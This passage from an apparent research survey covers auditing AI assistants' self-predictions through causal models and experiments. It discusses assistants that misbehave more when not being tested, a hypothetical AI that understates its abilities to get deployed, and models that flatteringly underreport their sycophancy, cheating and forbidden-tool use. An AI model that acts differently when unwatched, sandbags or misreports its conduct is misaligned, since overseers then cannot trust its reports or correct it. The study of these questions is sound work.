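An *intervention*, written do(line), replaces the second rule with "Line: present" and leaves the other two alone. There are still 500 tests and 500 cases of real use, but now all of them contain the line. The assistant misbehaves in 10 of the tests and 100 of the cases of real use, so

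P(misbehave | do(line)) = 11%

Removing the line from every context also gives 11%. The line therefore has no effect, even though the logs contain four times as much misbehaviour when it is absent.

The two calculations use the same behaviour rates but weight them differently. With t standing for test or real use,

P(misbehave | line seen) = Σ P(t | line) × P(misbehave | t, line)

P(misbehave | do(line)) = Σ P(t) × P(misbehave | t, line)

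Seeing the line raises the probability that the system is being tested from 50% to 89%, but adding the line does not turn real use into a test.

Seeing an instruction and setting it give the same answer when the full context c is specified. The assistant responds to the text it receives, so π(a|c) is the same whether c arose in the ordinary way or an auditor typed it in. The answers can differ only when the situation is partly described, because seeing and setting are then two ways of choosing the weights ν.

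### Which number a question is about

"What would you do if told no one was monitoring?" is a question about an intervention in which somebody tells the assistant this and everything else stays the same. The right answer is 11% if the question covers the assistant's contexts in general, and 20% if it covers only real use. The 4% from the logs is not the right answer to either version, because it reflects which contexts tend to contain the line.

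| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| In the logged contexts that contain the line, how often do you misbehave? | 4% |
| If someone added the line to a randomly chosen context, how likely would you be to misbehave? | 11% |
| If someone added the line during real use, how likely would you be to misbehave? | 20% |
| If someone added the line during a test, how likely would you be to misbehave? | 2% |

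An auditor who scores an answer of 11% against the logs will record an error of seven points, even though the answer is correct. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An assistant that has learned the pattern in the logs might sincerely say that it behaves better when told no one is monitoring, and an operator who believed it might add that line to the instructions as a safety measure. None of the four numbers measures how often the assistant misbehaves when no one is actually monitoring, because the line may be false.

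The line could also have a real effect if the assistant took it as a sign of a test. Suppose adding it lowers misbehaviour from 20% to 12% in real use and leaves it at 2% in tests. Then P(misbehave | do(line)) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%, against 11% without the line. The intervention makes some contexts look like tests to the assistant without turning them into tests. Auditors can measure such effects on real models by editing prompts and running them again. With logs alone, they would have to know which contexts were tests, then compare misbehaviour with and without the line separately for tests and real use.

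### What would have happened in one episode

Sometimes the question is about a single past conversation. The assistant misbehaved yesterday, there was no such line in its prompt, and the auditor asks what it would have done if the line had been there. Hammond and colleagues give the standard three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. **Infer the background facts.** Use what happened to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables.
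2. **Change the instruction.** Replace the rule for the line, and keep the updated background facts.
3. **Recompute.** Work out what the assistant does.

In the example, 92 of the contexts without the line involve misbehaviour, and 90 of those are real use. So the episode was real use with probability 90/92, or about 98%. The auditor then sets the line to "present". The third step depends on U₃, the random number behind the assistant's choice. U₃ was low enough to produce misbehaviour yesterday, and the rule for misbehaviour does not depend on the line, so the assistant would certainly still have misbehaved with the line present.

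The policy alone does not determine that answer. Suppose the assistant instead draws one random number for prompts with the line and a separate one for prompts without it. Every behaviour rate stays the same, but yesterday's draw is now independent of the other one, so the probability of misbehaviour becomes 98% × 20% + 2% × 2%, or about 19.6%. Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many deterministic rules usually fit the same probabilities, and that these rules can give different counterfactuals. Their convention is to use separate draws, reasoning that an agent with a random policy chooses afresh in each context.

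Work on language models has mostly used the same randomness for the actual and counterfactual outputs. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a sampler that gives every possible token a random bonus, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The bonuses follow a *Gumbel distribution*, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its probability. To generate the counterfactual output, one keeps the bonuses and changes the probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) adds a way to infer bonuses that could have produced a given text, so the method works even if nobody saved the originals.

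Suppose a model chose token A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, and an auditor wants to know what it would have chosen under a changed prompt with the same randomness. If the changed prompt raises A to 0.7, the model is certain to choose A again. If it lowers A to 0.3, the model still chooses A half the time, because half of the draws that let A win at 0.6 would also let it win at 0.3. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this method always favours the token the model produced, which is awkward if the edit changes what that token means. When an auditor swaps the labels on two options, the shared randomness favours the same letter, which now stands for the other choice.

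A third kind of answer allows the background facts to change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises this reasoning, which keeps every causal rule intact and explains the changed condition by different background facts. On this reading, if the line had been in yesterday's prompt, the conversation would probably have been a test, and the assistant would probably have behaved. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) connects this to theories that judge a counterfactual by what happens in the closest possible situation. Backtracking is possible only if that situation may have different background facts from the actual one. The earlier question about deferring to physicians was ambiguous in the same way, because the extra line could be the only change or could come with a whole hospital deployment.

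For most audits, it is better to ask how often a behaviour would occur under an intervention, such as a changed instruction, than what would have happened in one past episode. An auditor can check a predicted rate by sampling repeatedly. To check a claim about one past episode, the auditor must first choose a convention for handling the sampler's randomness, and the assistant has no access to the random numbers except through the tokens they produced.

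### Changes that the policy can adapt to

Hammond and colleagues extend causal models to agents that make decisions. A *structural causal game* has chance variables, decision variables and *utility* variables, which measure how well each agent does. It is a structural causal model in which the decision rules are unspecified. Once each agent chooses its rules, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model. For a language model, the decision is the response, the inputs to the decision are the context, and the decision rule is the policy π(a|c).

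A causal model that leaves the agent's decision rule unspecified can represent changes made either before or after the agent chooses that rule. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm whose hiring system sees only whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. If someone secretly forces the worker to attend, the firm keeps its existing hiring rule, and the worker's expected payoff can be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on that rule. If a public lottery decides who attends, the firm knows that a degree is no longer a sign of hard work, so its best rule is to hire everyone, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 4.25.

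A changed instruction can likewise mean a change to the assistant's input or a change to its training. The question "What would you do if your system prompt contained this line?" is normally about the assistant with its current weights. Even a strong reaction to the line would already be part of its policy. The question "What would you do if all your training prompts had contained this line?" is about an assistant whose training might have produced another policy. An assistant that knew its present policy perfectly could still get the second answer wrong, because that answer depends on how training works.

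### Belief as a way of acting

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors use structural causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) to define belief through behaviour alone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent believes a proposition φ if

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

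In their example, a war game, one side is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. The other side sees this move but not the first side's strength, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. In the equilibrium they describe, the first side always defends, and the second attacks only if it sees a retreat. So when the first side is weak, the second still holds back. It would also have held back if it had seen that its opponent was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that its opponent was weak. It therefore falsely believes that its opponent is strong.

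This definition does not require access to the agent's internal activity or rely on what the agent says, but it applies only to systems that can adapt. Sahbane and colleagues take their notion of an agent from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

To test a belief about the agent's own conduct, an auditor needs a choice that depends on that belief. Suppose a medical assistant can book a human reviewer before a physician replies to its answer. Let φ be "if the physician disputes my correct answer, I will give in". The auditor runs the situation three times: with no note, with a note saying that the assistant gives in to such challenges, and with a note saying that it does not. If the assistant books a reviewer after the first note but not after the second,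 its choice depends on whether it believes φ. The auditor can then tell which note matches the assistant's existing belief by checking whether it books a reviewer when given no note.

The result is a yes or a no, but the auditor can get closer to a probability by varying the stakes. Suppose that the assistant loses 10 points for wrongly giving in, that a reviewer always prevents this, and that the assistant chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. If booking a reviewer uses up 1 point, the assistant should book when its probability of giving in is above 10%. If booking uses up 3 points, the threshold is 30%. An assistant that books for 1 point but not for 3 acts as though its probability lies between 10% and 30%. That range would be about right for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, whose measured rate for physicians is about 21%.

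Many assistants never face a choice like this. If nothing an assistant does depends on whether it would give in, the second condition fails for both φ and its negation, so by this definition it has no belief either way. It might still represent the fact internally and begin to use it as soon as a reviewer became available. The auditor could count the assistant's reply to a direct question as the relevant action, but then the belief would be whatever the assistant says, and the auditor could no longer use the definition to detect a misreport.

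The proposition also raises two problems. First, Sahbane and colleagues define belief for propositions built from the values of variables with "and", "or" and "not". "If the physician disputes my answer, I will give in" is a conditional, and no single observation would reveal whether it is true if the physician never replied. Second, if the assistant observed its own future act, the observation may change the act, and a structural causal game cannot include such a loop. The auditor's notes should therefore report something that has already happened, such as how often other copies of the assistant gave in during earlier tests. The belief is then about the policy, and the observation can be true whatever the assistant does next.

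*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) presents a logic that can state the conditional directly, by combining an operator for what an agent knows with one for what might have happened if something else had been true. In its example, a rejected job applicant knows which qualifications would have secured an offer only if the counterfactual holds in every situation consistent with what the applicant has seen. By this standard, an assistant that cannot tell a test from real use does not know what it would do with a changed prompt if the answer differs between the two. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can check such statements for any system with finitely many states, but a language model and its possible conversations would be far too large to write out state by state.

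An agent may also be right about how it would act in a situation, yet act differently because it does not recognise that it is in that situation. Ordinary causal games assume that all the agents share correct beliefs about the game. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption and let each agent have its own beliefs about the game and about what the others believe. In their example, a human who can see an AI system's abilities tests whether it reports them honestly. The system thinks that the human is checking for dangerous abilities and can see only its report. It wants to be deployed, so it pretends to be less capable, and the human rejects it for dishonesty. If asked what it would do in an honesty test, this system could correctly answer "report truthfully", even though it misreported its abilities in this one because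 it did not recognise it as an honesty test.

### Beliefs about what would follow from a switch

An assistant's beliefs about acting differently can include beliefs about how others would react. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who think others might detect a change in their strategy. Two firms can each cooperate or sue. Suing brings a small gain r, and being sued costs a large amount p. In the usual analysis both firms sue, because suing is better whatever the other does. But suppose each firm thinks there is a probability ε that a decision to sue will leak, and that the other firm would then sue too. With r = 1, p = 100 and ε = 5%, a firm that otherwise expects the other to cooperate would gain 1 by suing but lose 5 on average, so it does better to cooperate.

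Halpern and Pass represent this with a function f(ω, i, σ′). It takes the current state ω, which includes everyone's strategies, and returns the state that would result if player i switched to strategy σ′. The player's probability for a state ω′ after the switch is the sum of its current probabilities for the states that f sends to ω′. This is the imaging rule from the straws example.

They then distinguish two kinds of belief. A player i believes φ if it gives φ probability 1. It *counterfactually* believes φ if it would give φ probability 1 "even if i were to switch strategies", whichever strategy it switched to. An assistant that is certain its operator will keep it running, but not certain the operator would do so if the assistant began to misbehave, has the ordinary belief but not the counterfactual one. An auditor who asks only "will the operator keep you running?" would not learn that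 the counterfactual belief is missing.

Halpern and Pass do not require players to believe that their own strategy would still be rational after they switched to another. That could hold only if every strategy available to the player would be rational if the player used it. They also allow a player's beliefs to change with the strategy, so a cautious player can predict different results from a reckless strategy than the same player would in a reckless frame of mind. Similarly, an assistant under a cautious system prompt may predict the results of a bolder prompt differently than it would under the bolder prompt. An auditor should ask for the prediction under both prompts.

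Halpern and Pass's structures cannot represent a false belief about one's own policy, because every player assigns probability 1 to the strategy it is playing. A player also knows which strategy it would be playing if it switched. The framework therefore suits questions about what an assistant thinks would happen if it acted differently. Checking whether the assistant is right about how it would act requires a representation in which it can be wrong.

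### What a competent policy reveals

A theorem about world models might seem to offer a way to get self-beliefs out of behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone with full access to the policy of a sufficiently competent and general agent can work out how the agent's environment behaves. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules do not change. The agent sees the state and receives goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

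√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of 101 steps and at most 0.022 for goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. One goal is "press button A, then pull the lever 100 times and see the door open at most k times". The other is "press button B, then pull the lever 100 times and see the door open more than k times". A perfect agent chooses the likelier outcome, so it presses B when k is 29 or less and A when k is 30 or more. The value of k at which it switches buttons therefore reveals the probability, even if the agent never states it.

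Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The method cannot work for agents that optimise only for the next step, because such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Random choice matters for language models because they sample their responses. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

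None of this yields a model of the agent. The theorem recovers the probability of the next state *given* an action, not which action the agent will take. Two competent agents in the same environment could behave differently, for example when several routes to a goal are equally good, and the method would recover the same environment from both. The method also requires access to the agent's policy. Someone who can query that policy under every goal can already find out the behaviour that a self-prediction is supposed to predict, but does not learn whether the agent could predict it.

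The theorem also does not establish that the agent uses or knows the recovered model, as Richens and colleagues state. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that a related theorem, for agents that adapt to changes in their environment, likewise leaves open whether the agent represents the causal model internally. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's own picture of the environment if they assume that it acts nearly optimally according to that picture. Even then, the result describes the environment rather than the agent's own behaviour. A partial exception might be an environment that contains other copies of the agent, where success could require predicting what they do.

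Offering choices could still be useful for self-prediction. An auditor could let an assistant bet either that it gave in to at most k of 100 physicians' challenges or that it gave in to more than k, and raise k until the assistant switched bets. An assistant that correctly believes its rate is 21% should switch at about 21. The bets should concern past conversations, so that the assistant cannot win by changing its behaviour. They would reveal its belief only if it tried to win them.

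## Asking a model to predict itself and scoring the answer

To infer a model's beliefs from its bets or bookings, an auditor has to build a situation for the purpose. Asking the model directly takes much less work. Researchers have tested such answers since at least 2023, and their results seem to conflict. Two groups found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, while a broader test found that a model's answers mostly describe AI assistants in general. Much of the conflict arises because the groups asked different questions and compared the answers with different things.

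### From a question to a score

An auditor starts with a set of situations in which the behaviour may differ. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, for example, each exam subject is one situation. The auditor samples the model's responses to measure how often the behaviour occurs in each situation, then asks the model for its predictions in separate conversations. If the prediction and the behaviour shared a conversation, the model could read its prediction and act to match it.

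The question can take several forms. A *direct rate* question asks how many times out of 100 the model would show a behaviour. A *forced choice* question describes two situations and asks in which one the model would be more likely to show it, which can produce a ranking without requiring the model to state an unflattering rate. An *item-informed* question includes the exact test item, such as the exam question and the user's pushback, so the model doesn't have to predict its behaviour from a partial description.

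The several scores in use measure different things. Suppose a model gives in to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of challenges in four subjects respectively. The table shows scores for four invented sets of predictions of these rates, with errors in percentage points.

| Predictions (%) | Correlation r | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| 20, 10, 40, 30 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
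| 25, 25, 25, 25 | undefined | 10 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | −1 | 20 | 0 |

The correlation r measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the measured rates, even if they are too high or too low overall. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between prediction and measurement. The *signed bias* is the average of prediction minus measurement, so a negative value means the model understates the behaviour on average.

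Three of these sets have the same mean error, but one ranks the subjects perfectly and another doesn't rank them at all. An auditor deciding where to test further needs the correlation. The bias also matters when deciding whether to deploy the model, because a model can rank every situation correctly and still understate every rate. Blandfort and Pawar use the correlation, r, as their main score and count a constant prediction as zero.

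Even perfect predictions would not reach r = 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect:

ceiling = √(variance of the true rates / variance of the measured rates)

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across subjects and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 9, the ceiling is √(100/181), or 0.74. A correlation of 0.37 would then be half the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate each ceiling by simulating pairs of repeat measurements, and exclude a model's results on an evaluation if the ceiling is below about 0.71. Their simulations start from measured rates that already include sampling error, so the ceilings are probably a little too high.

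### Picking out one's own words

An early version of the test checked only whether a model could identify its own next few words. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) introduced *hypothetical consistency*. Let g(p) be the model's response to a prompt p when it always picks the most likely next token, and let h(p) be a prompt that asks what the model's response to p would be. The model is hypothetically consistent if g(h(p)) means the same as g(p) for every p.

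Judging whether two texts mean the same thing is difficult, so Chen and colleagues used multiple choice. They took the opening of a Wikipedia passage or an everyday dialogue and offered five continuations: the model's own, one from each of three other models, and the one in the original text. All four models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 of different sizes. The Wikipedia articles were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. Each question came with one to ten solved examples to show the model what kind of answer was wanted.

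Guessing would score 20%, and the three smaller GPT-3 models did about that well. The largest scored 26 to 31% on Wikipedia and 30 to 37% on dialogue. Longer continuations did not help these models, though GPT-4 did improve with length. This is a poor result for GPT-3, especially since the model only had to recognise the right answer, not produce it. The test also doesn't show how a model succeeds when it does, since it might choose whichever continuation it rates as most fluent.

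### Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another model

A correct self-prediction need not come from self-knowledge. Any competent model can predict that it will say "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, dealt with this by adding a second model as a comparison, in what is now called a *cross-prediction* test:

1. Record how model M1 responds to many prompts, and extract a simple property of each response, such as its second character or whether it favours a short-term gain.
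2. Fine-tune M1 to answer hypothetical questions about those properties ("What would be the second character of your response?").
3. Fine-tune another model, M2, on the same questions with the same answers, all of which are about M1.
4. Ask both models to predict M1's responses on new datasets, without letting them reason in writing first.

If M1 is better than M2 at predicting M1's behaviour, even when M2 is the more capable model, M1 is probably using information that M2 did not get from the record of M1's behaviour. This result is the evidence for *privileged access*.

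Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, since Llama's accuracy was only 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, predicted itself less than one percentage point better than the other model predicted it.

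Two further results make memorised facts an unlikely explanation. The training examples contained only M1's most likely response, yet its predictions also roughly matched how often it gave less likely responses. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

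One weakness is that the questions given to M2 said "you" when the right answers were about M1, so M2's own behaviour may have interfered with its predictions. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of training examples to overcome this.

The advantage disappeared for the behaviours an auditor would most like to know about. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, any better than by guessing the most common answer. In a test of sycophancy, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%, so Llama had no special insight into its own sycophancy.

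### Does a hypothetical question only rephrase the original?

Some readers objected that the winning models were not introspecting. For example, a model might continue the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The hypothetical question asks for the second character of its response, so the right answer is "u". According to the objection, a fine-tuned model has learned to ignore the hypothetical framing and answer "What is the second letter of the next word?" M1 would then beat M2 only because M1 tends to pick the same word each time.

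Binder and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked for a property of the response because a model could otherwise succeed by ignoring everything except the original prompt. To answer "u", the model has to arrive at "Fuji" without writing it, then work out the requested property. They also point to the poor scores before training, which would be surprising if the hypothetical were just the same question in other words. The objectors can reply that training taught the models to ignore the hypothetical wording.

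The two sides may agree about the mechanism. Binder and colleagues suggest *self-simulation*, in which the network internally computes its likely response and then a property of that response. Whether this counts as introspection matters less to an auditor than what information it provides. The information is specific to the model, because M2 could not learn to answer as well. But it covers only the beginning of one response to one prompt, and anyone can get that by running the prompt, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Self-simulation would not show how often the model gives in to physicians over a thousand conversations.

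### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade and colleagues looked for the same advantage in models that nobody had trained to predict themselves. They define a separate ability for each thing a model might predict. Let s be the text so far and f any operation on the policy π. A model is *f-introspective* if it can directly and accurately compute f(π(a|s), s). For example, if f picks out the second word of the response, an f-introspective model can name that word in advance. As in Binder and colleagues' tests, the model must answer without written reasoning, because otherwise it could draft the response and read the answer from the draft.

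Their benchmark has 796 questions in four tasks:

- **Word prediction.** The model names a particular word in the response it would give, such as the third.
- **Ethical dilemmas.** The model predicts how it would divide its probability between two options after reasoning step by step.
- **Prompt reconstruction.** The model sees a text that it wrote and picks out which of several similar prompts produced it.
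- **Heads Up.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

The models listed in the results scored between 38% and 60% on word prediction. They all scored above 90% on Heads Up, so that task hardly distinguishes them. No model scored highest on every task, which suggests the tasks measure different abilities.

The dilemmas need a score for comparing probability distributions. Naphade and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

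KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a)/q(a)]

Suppose a model chooses option A with probability 80% after reasoning. If it had forecast 70%, the divergence is 0.026. If its immediate answer to the dilemma, without reasoning, had given A a probability of 50%, the divergence for that answer is 0.193, so the forecast predicted the final choice better. A forecast of 0% for something that does happen gives an infinite divergence.

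For GPT-5.2, the forecasts were on average much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. This is evidence against the idea that asking the model about its later choice just rephrases the dilemma, because the model answered the two questions differently. But part of the improvement could come from caution. KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a prompt that only made the model less sure could lower the divergence. Asking what a typical AI system would conclude after careful thought would help separate the two explanations.

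Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another. On average, models scored higher at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them (p = 0.021, so a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage). This is weaker evidence of privileged access than Binder and colleagues' result, because the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour, whereas Binder and colleagues had trained theirs on thousands of examples.

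### Whose behaviour does the answer describe?

A cross-prediction test checks whether other models could have given the answer. Blandfort and Pawar added a simpler check, the *generic-subject control*, in which the model answers the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answer about itself draws on self-knowledge, that answer should predict the model's behaviour better than its answer about AI agents in general does.

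Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations measure demographic bias, exam knowledge, sycophancy, choosing wrong answers for extra points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools under pressure, breaking an airline's policy, handing the airline's customer over to a human, and misconduct by agents in scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die. The twelve models include three frontier ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice because it ran with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar dropped pairs of a model and an evaluation that had too little reliable variation, which left 93. The table gives averages over those pairs, with errors in percentage points.

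| Basis for the prediction | r | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| Its answer about itself, from the exact items | 0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the exact items | 0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact items | 0.35 | 22 | −8 |
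| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 18 | −1 |

A model's description of itself was almost useless for predicting where it would misbehave. Showing the model the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the model was asked about AI agents in general rather than about itself (the difference of about 0.03 is well within the margin of error). Other models' answers about themselves were a better guide to where a given model would misbehave than its own answers, and the average of the other models' measured rates was better still.

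That last method is not a standard that self-prediction has to beat, since it uses measurements from the very situations in question. A model could have real self-knowledge and still lose to it. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If r_pool is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share of the reliable variation is about

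1 − (r_pool / c)²

This was only about 4% for exam knowledge, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking the airline's policy. Even for policy-breaking, item-informed self-predictions reached only r = 0.11. That correlation is weak evidence for or against self-knowledge, because it is based on seven situations per model and the model saw only the start of each long episode.

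A more direct test scored each model's item-informed answers against every model's behaviour. If the answers came from self-knowledge, they should fit the model that gave them better than they fit other models. They correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of others. Models also showed no clear advantage in predicting themselves from records of past behaviour. When a model saw its own measured rates in some situations and predicted the rest, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, reached 0.28 for the same model.

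The models may still have a little self-knowledge. Item-informed self-predictions had a small correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, even after allowing for the other models' behaviour. The correlation came mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. But a model could produce it merely by reading the test items differently from the other models, so Blandfort and Pawar treat it as necessary for self-knowledge but not as proof of it.

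The models' predictions may have been wrong because the descriptions they were given suggested different situations from the ones in the tests. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by having another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, then measuring behaviour in those. If this explained the errors, the predictions should have fitted the new scenarios better. They did for demographic bias, where the correlation was 0.53 with the new scenarios and 0.35 with the original test. On sycophancy the predictions fitted neither, and on two other evaluations they fitted the original test better. Mismatched situations can therefore explain some of the errors but not the general failure.

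The comparison between small and frontier models is less conclusive. Frontier models did not describe themselves measurably better than small ones, but the margin of error allows for a modest advantage. Blandfort and Pawar ran the models between June and August 2026, so the results don't cover the latest releases.

The main findings deserve some trust because Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their expectations before scoring the final test data, then scored it once. Of thirteen expectations, nine held and one held in part. One that failed was that models would show special insight into their exam knowledge and use of forbidden tools. Earlier data had hinted at this, but the effect disappeared in the final test.

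### The flattering answer

The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make models' predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for the generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analyses, although they had predicted in advance that models would understate their rates.

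The answers suggest why. When the model answered from a description, 72% of its individual answers about itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the question was changed only to ask about AI agents instead. A model asked "would you" tends to state a rule ("I would not"), but when asked about a generic agent it estimates how often the behaviour happens. The rule is a good answer to a question about what the model intends or approves of, and is an error only when an auditor records it as a frequency.

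Clearer questions can make a model's self-predictions worse. Given only a loose description of the situation, one Gemini model predicted, on average, that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When the prompt explained exactly what the test counted as cheating, its prediction fell to zero. Informal wording and promises of anonymity did not reliably help. Asking about forbidden tools in slang, with an acknowledgement that "models do this", produced informative answers from one model but flat denials or noise from the others.

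Asking a model about AI agents in general, instead of about itself, removes much of the flattery and gives an equally accurate ranking of situations. The two rankings are noticeably different, though, so removing the flattery from the model's answers about itself would not reproduce its generic answers. The generic answers also have a slightly larger mean error. An auditor who needs a rate for a particular model should therefore use the generic answer as a starting estimate, not as a measurement.

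### Why the results differ

Binder and colleagues asked models about one response to one prompt, which a network can partly compute while reading the question, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many contexts. If a single pass through the network doesn't represent such a rate, the model cannot find it by simulating itself. The results from Binder and colleagues fit this explanation, since their models lost their advantage in predicting themselves on long responses and on sycophancy.

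Item-informed questions fall between the two kinds, because the model sees a single prompt but must predict a behaviour that may take several turns. Blandfort and Pawar found a possible sign of self-simulation with these questions. In preliminary tests, they showed models exact exam questions and asked how a different named model would do. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Working through the exam question apparently influenced the prediction, whichever model it was about. This may be a kind of privileged information, but the model does not seem to treat it as information about itself.

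The choice of behaviour also matters. General knowledge about AI assistants is little help in predicting the second character of a model's response, because there is no general fact about what that character will be. Naphade and colleagues likewise chose tasks on which models gave very different responses. For sycophancy and cheating, however, training data includes a great deal about how assistants behave, and models have been trained to express disapproval of some of that behaviour. A model's answer can therefore more easily reflect general knowledge or present the model in a flattering way.

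Each experiment rules out different explanations. Binder and colleagues trained M2 on examples of M1's behaviour, which tests whether that record is enough to predict M1. The rival models in Naphade and colleagues' experiment had no such record. Neither experiment asked the generic question, and Blandfort and Pawar did not train a rival model on each target's responses. Running all these comparisons on the same tasks would show how much of the disagreement between the results comes from the models and how much comes from the tests.

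### When stated intentions match behaviour

Some self-reports do correlate with behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) compared two kinds of questionnaire on eleven models. The Big Five personality test asks about broad traits, such as whether the respondent is generally cautious. Questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, from social psychology, ask about a specific act in a specific setting, such as whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

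Kocielnik and colleagues varied each model's settings and system prompt, and checked whether its behaviour shifted along with its answers. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did much better, but the result depended on whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation:

| Behaviour | r in the same conversation | r in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
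| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the match between self-reports and behaviour disappeared. The self-reports were fairly stable between the two set-ups but the behaviour was not, which suggests that the questionnaire had been influencing what the model did next. An auditor who asked and tested in one conversation would have mistaken this influence for self-knowledge. The match for honesty was much more stable. For implicit bias, models in both set-ups produced more stereotyped responses when they expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes.

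Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall match between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every exam subject. The two findings are compatible because the questions and scores were different, but they are a reason not to describe any model as simply good or bad at reporting its own behaviour. Giving models a character to play made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match.

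Models can be very consistent about which outcomes they prefer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices in four subject areas, and the rankings predicted other choices of the same kind with 94% accuracy on average. However, consistent stated choices do not guarantee that a model will act in line with them.

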